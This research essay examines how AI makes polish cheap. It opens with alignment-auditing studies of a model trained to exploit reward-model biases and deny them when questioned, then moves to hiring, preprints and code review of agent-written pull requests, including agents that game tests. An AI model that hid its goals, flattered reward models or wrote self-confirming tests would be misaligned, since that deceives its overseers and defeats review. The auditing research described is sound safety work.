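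*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model first learned about 52 fictional reward-model biases from synthetic documents. Further training rewarded it for acting on these biases and for hiding that it was doing so. One bias, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Others favoured film recommendations or needless decimal places.

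A reader might find chocolate in a savoury recipe strange, but would have no reason to connect it with a film recommendation at the end of a science answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that because the biases are artificial, outside reviewers can't detect them from the outputs alone.

Anthropic then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it was hiding. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on their access. The team that failed was closest to the position of an ordinary reviewer,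 who may be able to try a system out but can't see how it was trained. It was only one team, so its failure is suggestive at best.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with similar tools did worse on the same exercise, solving it in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internals. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the investigator, so the figures may overstate its ability.

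The December 2025 replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They left five of the biases out of the stage that rewarded the model for exploiting them. The model also exploited those five more after that training, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. However, it had read about the five in the documents, so it didn't discover them itself.

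They also tested how well the model kept its secret by having an automated interrogator hold 100 separate conversations with it at each stage of training. Before the model was trained to conceal the secret, the interrogator could get it to confess. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator already knew what the model was hiding.

In one published exchange, a model's answer about photosynthesis gives an efficiency figure both as a percentage and as odds, and ends by recommending documentaries. The user asks why. Before its training in concealment, the model cites biases in the reward models used to train it. After that training, it says that it finds odds helpful and that the documentaries are valuable suggestions. An innocent model that happened to like odds and documentaries could have given the same reply.

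Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited biases as different as population figures in brackets and advice to vote. But the pattern also appears with chemistry and other technical writing, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the secret. The method in *Diff Mining* detects changes that training made to the model's word probabilities. It picked out words such as "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, and "chocolate", as well as the common theme of AI. Both methods require access to the model itself, which someone reviewing its work may not have.

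How easily auditors find a hidden aim also depends on how the model acquired it. The 56 models in *AuditBench* each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with them identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Researchers planted the aim in all these experiments, so the results can't show how often models develop one by accident. Planted aims may also be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, because this sort of narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside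 a model.

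## Job applications and scientific papers after writing became cheap

Spence's model was about hiring, where economists have also best measured what happens when a signal becomes almost effortless to produce. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it easy to write a good cover letter or a fluent scientific abstract. Freelance sites and paper repositories have records from before and after, so researchers can compare the two periods. As in the invented example of 1,000 pull requests, good writing could have stopped being informative, the pool of people submitting could have changed, or good writing could have become a bad sign. There is some evidence of each effect.

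### What employers paid for a tailored application

On Freelancer.com, people hire strangers for small jobs such as building a website. Applicants send a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin explains that an employer may get around 60 applications within minutes, so any information beyond the bid is valuable. For *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Jesse Silbert obtained the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and 2.7 million applications.

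An applicant can perfect one letter and send it to a hundred employers, so good English needn't reflect any effort on a particular job. Galdin and Silbert therefore focused on tailoring, or how closely a proposal engages with the specific job. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring marks counted double towards a total out of 18. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no tailoring marks. In a small check, the model's marks matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks matched each other.

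Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Galdin and Silbert found no clear premium for the four general qualities.

Employers had good reason to care about proposal scores. Proposals that workers spent longer on scored higher, even compared with others by the same person. Hired workers whose proposals scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals were this informative even though the average applicant spent only a minute and a half on one.

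For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only $14.85. Scores varied more than before, so proposals hadn't all become alike, but a higher score no longer went with a better chance of a five-star result. The time workers spent on their applications still predicted success about as well as it had before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer infer that effort from how well a proposal fitted the job. One weakness of this evidence is that ratings exist only for people who got the job, and employers may have had other reasons for choosing those whose proposals were poor.

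### A cover-letter tool that only some workers could use

On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which produces tailored cover letters. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

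The study used a difference-in-differences design to measure how the tool changed people's letters. It took the change among workers with access to the tool and subtracted the change among workers without it. The difference is the tool's effect, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Simply comparing letters before and after the launch would attribute to the tool the effects of anything else that changed that spring. Subscribers were also far more active on the site, so a comparison of workers with and without access would mix the tool's effect with other differences between the groups.

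OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, which might have affected the two groups differently. Cui and colleagues allowed for this, but had to assume that any difference had stabilized within a month. On that assumption, access to the tool increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. The figure is low because most people with access still wrote most of their letters without the tool. The estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations.

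Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of a callback (a message from the employer) by about half a percentage point, compared with an average chance of about 7%. After the launch, the gain was about a quarter of a point. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% according to the September 2025 draft by Cui and colleagues, and by 52% according to their November 2026 revision.

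This figure compares all letters before the launch with all letters after it, without a control group, so other AI tools may have caused part of the fall. The 2025 draft found a similar drop after allowing for GPT-4. However, Galdin and Silbert found that the reward for tailoring on the same site started to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared, several months before the AI Bid Writer, and shrank further once the tool was available. The 52% is therefore better evidence about the effect of easier writing in general than about one product. The two studies also share a site and much of a period, so they aren't fully independent.

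Applicants used the tool for only about 17% of letters after its launch, but employers also gave less weight to tailoring in the others. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. ChatGPT presumably wrote some of the rest. But anyone who still read the job post carefully and wrote their own letter got less credit for it as imitations became more common.

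Employers who had hired someone on the site shortly before the launch roughly halved the weight they gave to tailoring, while the others reduced it by just over a quarter. Few employers hired often enough to learn from their mistakes, so Cui and colleagues suggest that they reacted to news about AI or to an unusual number of polished letters.

### Who gets hired when letters stop working

If employers can't recognise good workers from their proposals, they may hire worse ones. Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how much worse. They couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' bids and the time workers spent on proposals, using a model in which abler workers find it easier to tailor a proposal. They then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, except that proposals took no effort to write and gave employers no information about ability. In this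 market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Able workers lost out because they tended to need higher pay, and without informative proposals they couldn't show that they were worth it. Employers relied instead on price and on visible characteristics such as reputation and country, which explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average pay fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker workers, so employers were about as well off as before and workers bore most of the loss.

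The 19% and 14% describe an extreme case and are not counts of real hires. Real employers were still paying something for tailored letters in 2024. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed or the winning bids in the five months after the AI Bid Writer's launch. Hiring may still have got worse, because the jobs could have gone to less able people. But employers could also use workers' reputation scores, which summarise past reviews, and the link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. A first-time job seeker has no such score, so losing the letter as evidence might do more damage in an ordinary labour market.

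In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the share from people never previously hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%. AI may have contributed by making it quicker to apply, but Galdin and Silbert didn't test this, and newcomers aren't necessarily less able. Cui and colleagues saw no large rise in applications after the AI Bid Writer's launch, possibly because the site limits how many each member can send.

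### Recruiters who learn that AI helped

On Freelancer.com, workers chose whether to use AI. Researchers at Tilburg University instead assigned AI use at random in two field experiments, reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February.

In the first experiment, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students who were looking for work to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. One group could use ChatGPT and the other couldn't. Two recruiters from the chosen company marked each letter without knowing there were two groups.

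Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Marks rose most at the bottom of the range, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong letters. This is consistent with the letters becoming less informative about the students. However, Abbas Nejad and colleagues measured ability by the letters' own marks, so the result doesn't directly show that the letters became a worse guide to anything else about the students, such as their university grades.

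In spring 2024, students with ChatGPT 3.5 were no more likely to get an interview than students without it. The tool improved openings and closings, whereas recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. It also reduced language errors by more than a third but made the text harder to read because it used longer words. Its failure to write convincingly about motivation is probably the finding most outdated by newer models.

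In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each marked five letters from the first. Some didn't know AI had been used, some knew that ChatGPT had helped with an unspecified number of letters, and some knew which ones. Recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew which letters were written with AI help gave higher marks to strong letters written without it than recruiters who had to guess did, and they were more willing to interview the writers of those letters. They didn't mark down the letters written with AI help. One interpretation is that a general suspicion of AI deprives good writers of some of the credit for their work, and that reliable information about how a letter was written restores it.

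The evidence for this is fairly thin. The experiment used 12 letters. Only four were in the top third, two written with AI help and two without. Recruiters preferred the two unaided letters even when they were told nothing about AI, so much of the difference came from the letters themselves. The labels were also accurate, whereas a real employer would usually have to take the applicant's word about AI use.

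### Complex writing in scientific papers

Good prose in a scientific paper used to help editors and reviewers in much the way a tailored letter helped employers. It was weak evidence of good research, because someone who can describe a finding precisely has probably thought hard about it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dating from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints cover most of the sciences, as well as law and the humanities.

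To identify AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two versions to find which words the model used more often. They flagged later abstracts that resembled the model's writing and counted a scientist as an AI user from the first flagged abstract onwards.

After scientists appeared to start using AI, they posted more papers than similar scientists who didn't appear to use it. The increase was 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. For particular groups of authors, it ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%. With increases this large, a larger share of the submissions editors choose from comes from people who use AI.

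But the method could exaggerate the increase. Someone who happens to have a productive year writes more abstracts, and so has more chances of being flagged. The extra output would then look like a result of using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise.

The study measured the complexity of writing with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. Its measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where the measure of quality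 was reviewers' scores.

Errors in either measure could distort this result. The detector probably counts papers as human work when their authors thoroughly rewrote the model's text. The flagged papers would then come disproportionately from authors who edited least, and the reversal might reflect carelessness with AI more than AI use itself. An abstract may also be unrepresentative of the rest of the paper, since an author may have used AI for only one of them.

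Publication is a rough measure of merit. A preprint from spring 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review, and some fields are much slower than others. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field, and the conference scores aren't affected by the delay. But reviewers read the prose as well as the results, so neither measure rules out the possibility that they marked down the most elaborate AI-assisted papers for sounding like ChatGPT, even when the research was sound.

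The reversal is also less useful to an editor than it seems, because it holds among AI-assisted papers and an editor usually can't tell which those are. When AI-assisted papers are mixed with others, the opposite trends partly cancel, so an editor may learn very little from complex prose.

Freelancer.com shows a similar pattern. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that workers spent longest on got lower scores for tailoring, perhaps because workers were replacing wording that echoed the job post with their own. Cui and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the tool's letters were sent within a minute, but that workers got more offers when they spent longer editing. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, which averaged 0.44%. People may put more work into applications for jobs that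 suit them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. Still, employers may be noticing something about these letters that a tailoring score doesn't measure.

### No measure of intent

These studies compare writing with five-star ratings, callbacks, interview offers, publication and reviewers' scores, which all concern how good a person or a piece of work is or appears to be. None of the studies measured intent, and a freelancer who planned to misuse a client's passwords could still collect five stars. The studies are good evidence that writing became a weaker sign of ability and effort once it was easy to produce. They can't show whether good writing ever helped anyone recognise bad faith, or whether AI has changed that.

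### The penalty for writing in a second language

Writing well in English takes more effort for someone who grew up speaking another language, however good they are at chemistry or programming. In Spence's terms, the effort needed to send the signal depended on native language as well as ability, so fluent prose partly separated native speakers from everyone else. On this view, AI removes an unfair penalty on non-native speakers, along with some of the prejudice in reviewers' judgments.

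The results from Kusumegi and colleagues are what one would expect if language had been holding people back. Output rose 89.3% among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. However, names and employers are a crude guide to anyone's first language, and a rise in preprints doesn't prove that journals treat their authors more fairly.

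Correcting someone's English can make their ability easier to see. Abbas Nejad and colleagues discuss an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, who gave some job seekers on a freelance site a tool that corrected errors in their résumés. Most of the job seekers came from countries where English isn't the main language. Those with the tool did better at finding work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. If the errors had been a reliable sign of poor work, employers should have been less satisfied with some of those hires.

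The fairness argument is stronger for fluency than for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid for evidence that an applicant had understood the job, but no detectable amount for general qualities such as clear English. A person can show that understanding in imperfect English. AI made both fluency and tailoring easy to produce, so it removed a barrier that had little to do with ability, but also a signal closely related to it.

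Some of the people who gain from better English may therefore lose elsewhere. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before ChatGPT, employers treated bids from South Asian workers as if they were about $49 higher than bids from similar workers in English-speaking countries. The estimates can't separate prejudice from differences in ability that the proposals didn't reveal. A proposal about two standard deviations better would have made up for the difference at the old premium of $25.67, but at the 2024 premium it would have to be more than three standard deviations better. In their simulation, hiring changed much less between countries than between more and less able workers, so the people most at risk are able workers from groups that employers distrust.

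The signals that employers and editors use in place of writing also affect who benefits. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the gains for scientists outside the famous universities. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com have already begun giving more weight to past reviews. A newcomer there can now send a fluent letter, but it is less likely than before to make up for having no reviews.

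## How polish changes the scrutiny that code receives

Employers reading cover letters on Freelancer.com could only decide how much to believe them, but a maintainer reviewing a pull request can also check the code, and chooses how thoroughly to do so. Polish might therefore affect how carefully reviewers check the code as well as what they conclude about its author. The effect on checking could be more serious, because a reviewer who thinks too highly of a contributor may still find a bug, but probably not after deciding to stop reading early.

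### A theory drawn from practitioners' accounts

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) use the term "surface plausibility" for the way AI-written code reads as clean and idiomatic, which makes it look correct whether or not it is. Their main claim is that surface plausibility reduces the attention a reviewer gives to a change, so the review catches fewer problems. Reviewers also approve polished code faster, which they attribute to the reduced attention.

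Polish can hide a defect even from an attentive reader. One practitioner wrote that "plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." A wrong assumption in well-named, well-formatted code is less likely to get a second look than a sloppy line.

Reviewers who are sceptical of AI code read it more closely, so they find more problems but take longer. Their scepticism could cancel out the effect of polish, but polish also makes reviewers less sceptical. Another practitioner says that people who see a polished block of code "assume it's safe unless something obvious jumps out". Reviewers who have watched a model give different answers to the same request are harder to reassure.

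The theory is based on what people write about code review rather than on direct observation of it. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles, blog posts and Reddit threads, used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three copies of a model then labelled the sample: one neutral, one looking for ways AI might harm review, and one looking for ways it might help. The researchers used the resulting 4,838 labels, each tied to quotations, to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them, largely by hand.

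They call the result a proposed theory, not a validated one. Thousands of documents add little support for a claim if their writers are repeating one another. Several of the quotations about polish describe how other people review. Some of the writers sell reviewing tools, and AI may have written some of the documents.

The theory also includes a rival explanation for shallow reviews. Agents produce more code for each reviewer to read, and overloaded reviewers skim whether or not the code is polished. Since AI brought the polish and the volume at about the same time, observing that reviewers skim wouldn't show which one caused it.

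### Experiments that varied the polish

To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same flawed change, tidy for some and rough for others, and count the flaws they found. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) ran a related study of comments, the explanatory notes in code, in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* They asked 173 programmers to attempt a JavaScript puzzle, then showed them an AI's solution, with AI-written comments for some and none for others. They measured adoption by how closely each person's final answer resembled the AI's. Comments significantly affected adoption whatever the programmer's expertise, although Li and colleagues had expected experts to be less affected.

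This experiment was about using code, not reviewing it, and comments can be a good reason to use code because they make it easier to understand. Li and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Börstler and Paech, who found that comments made programmers think code was more readable regardless of how good the comments were.

The software company Atlassian ran an experiment closer to the ideal design, but with prose instead of code. It gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests. Some read a rough version, and others read one that AI had tidied.

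Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw, 15% less likely to flag the second, and 18% less willing to give feedback. These appear to be relative differences, so if half the readers of the rough version had flagged the first flaw, about 39% of the polished version's readers would have. Atlassian doesn't give the underlying rates or any margins of error. Readers of the polished version were also 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort, so they took polish as a sign of effort even though AI had supplied it.

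They also spent 62% longer on the polished version, which doesn't fit the simplest theory, that people see polish, relax and approve quickly. The AI had replaced plain words with business language and added formatting. Readers may have focused on the wording and had less attention left for the plan, in which case the polish hid the flaws more than it reassured readers. But expectations seem to matter too. When Atlassian marked the polished proposal "Early Draft" and explicitly asked for feedback, people became about as willing to criticise it as the rough version.

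It is uncertain how much of this applies to code, which reviewers can run as well as read. Managers and people over 45 found the flaws about equally often in both versions, but entry-level staff and people under 30 found them much less often in the polished one. Experienced maintainers might also be less affected by polish, although expertise made no difference in the experiment with JavaScript comments.

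### Repeated code and milder comments

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined real pull requests for code that repeats something the project already has, a flaw that has little to do with how code looks. Programmers try to avoid such repetition because someone who later fixes a bug in one copy may miss the other. A reviewer can't spot it by reading the new code alone, however carefully.

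AI-written duplicates often do the same job as existing code in different words, so searching for matching text misses them. Huang and colleagues instead used a model that turns each function (a named block of code that does one job) into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

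redundancy score = max cos(new function, existing function)

"Cos" is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers first removed functions that the pull request's author had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Each score describes only the most repetitive function in a pull request, so the averages aren't percentages of duplicated code. More conventional measures, such as lines added and the complexity of the logic, differed little between agents and people.

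Huang and colleagues ran review comments through a model that classifies emotions, and found less anger, disgust and fear in comments on agents' work than on people's. Comments on agents' work also had more joy and neutral language, but more sadness too. They interpret this to mean that AI code looks plausible enough for reviewers to become less vigilant, so repetition builds up unnoticed.

The evidence for that connection is indirect. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, because calculating similarity took a lot of computation. The emotion data come from a sample of 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects. The study therefore doesn't test whether reviewers were gentler about the changes that contained duplicates. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances of producing one high score, so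 agents could score higher even if their functions were no more repetitive. And the emotion classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

Comments could also be milder simply because there is little point in getting angry at a machine. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests in the same projects. An instruction to fix a failing check probably reads as neutral even if the reviewer is fed up. Some reviewers do know about the repetition. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes are harder to approve, 27% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or difficulty of maintenance.

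### Reviewers who say they are stricter

The survey by Rahman and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that polish has made reviewers complacent. Of its 239 respondents, 64.9% said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human one, while 10.9% said they start with more. 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Among those who found AI changes harder to approve, 29% mentioned the danger that Agarwal and colleagues describe, which is code that looks convincing but contains subtle errors or wrong assumptions.

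The difference was especially clear when respondents still had doubts. Rahman and colleagues asked them what they would typically do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available.

| Typical response to remaining doubt | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
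| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The remaining respondents, about 5% in each case, said that it varied.

Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents gave the AI version a lower rating than a higher one. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from a human, so authorship alone probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

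Records of what reviewers did look less strict than the survey answers. In the same paper as their theory, Agarwal and colleagues analysed pull requests on GitHub. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, 41% of agents' refactors went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For people's work, the share was no more than about 14% for any type of change. In the survey, AI authorship reduced reviewers' willingness to accept a change without explanation most for refactors, yet some projects merged many of agents' refactors with no recorded review. The survey and the records cover different people, and the records include the first months of widespread agent use, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone broke their own rule.

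### How distrust and light checking can coexist

Both sets of findings could be accurate, because the question about remaining doubt applies only when a reviewer has a doubt, and polish may prevent one from arising. Suppose reviewers have doubts about 30% of human-written changes and block 19.4% of those, as the survey would suggest. They would block about six changes in every 100. If polish leaves them with doubts about only 10% of AI-written changes and they block 43.9% of those, they would block about four in every 100. The 30% and 10% are invented, but they show how reviewers could follow a stricter rule for AI code and still block less of it.

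General distrust of AI code also gives a reviewer little idea of where to look. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking and found that programmers looked for longer at code labelled as AI-written but scanned it no more finely, although many said they had been more thorough. People can also misjudge what they look at during a review. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at authors' profile pictures but only 2% said they had.

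A third reason is lack of time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, about how they supervise their own coding agents. Many judged the work by the agent's plan, by test results or by skimming the output. In the study's interpretation, these shortcuts helped them cope with more code than they could read. Some knowingly took shortcuts when little was at stake, for example by letting an agent run freely on a prototype. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. Someone answering a survey may well be thinking of the serious cases.

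Reading every line also protects less when the reviewer doesn't know the language well, because they have little to judge by except how the code looks. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

### Whether reviewers are checking agents' work more or less

By one measure, projects are checking agents' work much more as they get used to it, whereas they would be checking it less if polish steadily wore down reviewers' vigilance. Agarwal and colleagues collected the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady 14% or so for human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose,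 from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours, although people's pull requests still took about eight hours.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of weakening oversight among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Approval of human work in the same projects fell between January and June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

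Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people check less after repeatedly finding little wrong. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more. The agents were updated that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The median time before a review arrived also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers attribute this to pull requests waiting in a queue, but their data can't distinguish time spent waiting from time spent reading.

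Both trends could be real. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone had reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at how reviewers behaved. More changes could get a review even as the typical review gets lighter. The study periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025, when unreviewed merges were only beginning to fall.

The choice of projects can affect the answer as much as the choice of measure. In popular projects with at least one agent-written pull request, Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. When they restricted the comparison to projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the figure dropped to 29%. In those projects, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so some pull requests with no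 recorded review may still have been read.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. The table gives averages for the whole period across the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied. For agents' work, the "author" is the developer who started the agent.

| Humans who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
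| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who used it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the share for agents drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both definitions as defensible. Someone worried about honest mistakes might reasonably prefer the first, since the developer didn't write the code and may notice its errors. Only the second makes sense for malicious changes, because a developer who asked an agent for a backdoor won't object to it.

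### When polished code is usually right

If polished code is usually correct, reviewers can sensibly scrutinize it less and spend the time on other things. De Icaza's account of how AI fixes to SwiftTerm have improved suggests that this is increasingly the case. That account is also more recent than most of the evidence. Huang, Yu, Duma and their colleagues all used AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since then.

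Whether reviewers can afford to relax depends on three quantities:

flawed changes merged = changes submitted × share with flaws × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose a project receives 100 changes, 40% have flaws, and reviewers miss a quarter of those, so 10 flawed changes get in. A better model then cuts the flawed share to 10%, and reviewers relax and miss half of them. Only five flawed changes get in, and the reviewers have saved time. But if the better model also leads people to submit 300 changes, 15 get in. The objection holds only while the improvement in the code outweighs both the extra volume and the lost attention. Reviewers would struggle to tell when this stops being true, because they learn about the flaws they missed only later, if at all.

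The flaws that remain may also be harder to see, because better models presumably get rid of the obvious mistakes first. De Icaza says agents still tend to take the shortest route to passing a test, without considering the rest of the library. A fix like that can look finished to anyone who doesn't know the library well.

De Icaza still checks contributions as carefully as before. He runs AI review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on each one before reading it line by line, and he says they routinely find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. His good experience reflects better checking as well as better code, and a maintainer who received the same code but lacked these tools might do worse.

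He also believes that every pull request comes from somebody who ran into a real problem and cared enough to send a fix. That inference doesn't depend on polish, since a clumsy fix would be just as good a sign that the problem exists. It is probably safer for a specialised library like SwiftTerm than for a famous project, where a merged change looks good on a CV.

Better models do not make deliberate faults rarer. As honest contributors' code improves, reviewers learn from experience that polished changes are usually safe. The more they skip review on that basis, the more unexamined code an attacker can hide a fault in.

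## Tests and documentation written by the author of the code

A reviewer who has no time to read every line of a pull request can still run its tests. If a test passes, the program produced the required result on that input, regardless of who wrote the code or what they wanted. Clean style and a fluent description provide no such check, because a reviewer can only read them.

Before AI, reviewers inferred three things from a passing test suite: that somebody had made an effort, that the code behaved as the tests required, and that the tests required the right behaviour. A coding agent can write the suite in minutes, so a passing suite no longer shows effort. It still shows how the code behaves on the tested inputs. Running the tests could never show that they required the right behaviour, but reviewers trusted that they did, partly because a person who had spent days on the tests had probably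 thought about what the software was for.

### How one misreading produces both the code and the test

Suppose a library asks a coding agent to calculate fines from the rule "20 cents a day, with a three-day grace period". The library means that people up to three days late pay nothing, while anyone later than that pays for every late day. The agent takes the rule to mean that the first three days are free for everyone. It writes:

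fine = 20 cents × max(0, days late − 3)

The "max" part stops the fine from falling below zero. The agent then adds two tests, one checking that a book two days late incurs no fine and the other that a book five days late incurs a fine of 40 cents. Both tests pass, but the library wanted to charge $1.00 for the second book.

The tests can't catch the mistake because the expected answer of 40 cents came from the same misreading as the code. They also make the mistake harder to fix. If a librarian notices the problem and somebody corrects the function, it will return $1.00, the test will fail, and the correction will look like a bug.

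People who write their own tests make this mistake too, but AI-written tests may depend on the code even more closely. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) note that people often work out tests from a program's requirements, whereas studies of AI-written tests usually give the model the finished code as its main input. Tests written this way may only record what the code does. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, argues that a model aiming for a passing test suite will write tests that confirm its own code rather than ones that could prove it wrong.

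But shared errors aren't inevitable. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which models given faulty code sometimes wrote tests that exposed the fault, though less often than models given correct code. They also cite evidence that documentation helps a model work out what the code was supposed to do. If a different person or agent had written the library's tests from the rule alone, they might have read the rule the other way, and the failing test would have revealed the ambiguity.

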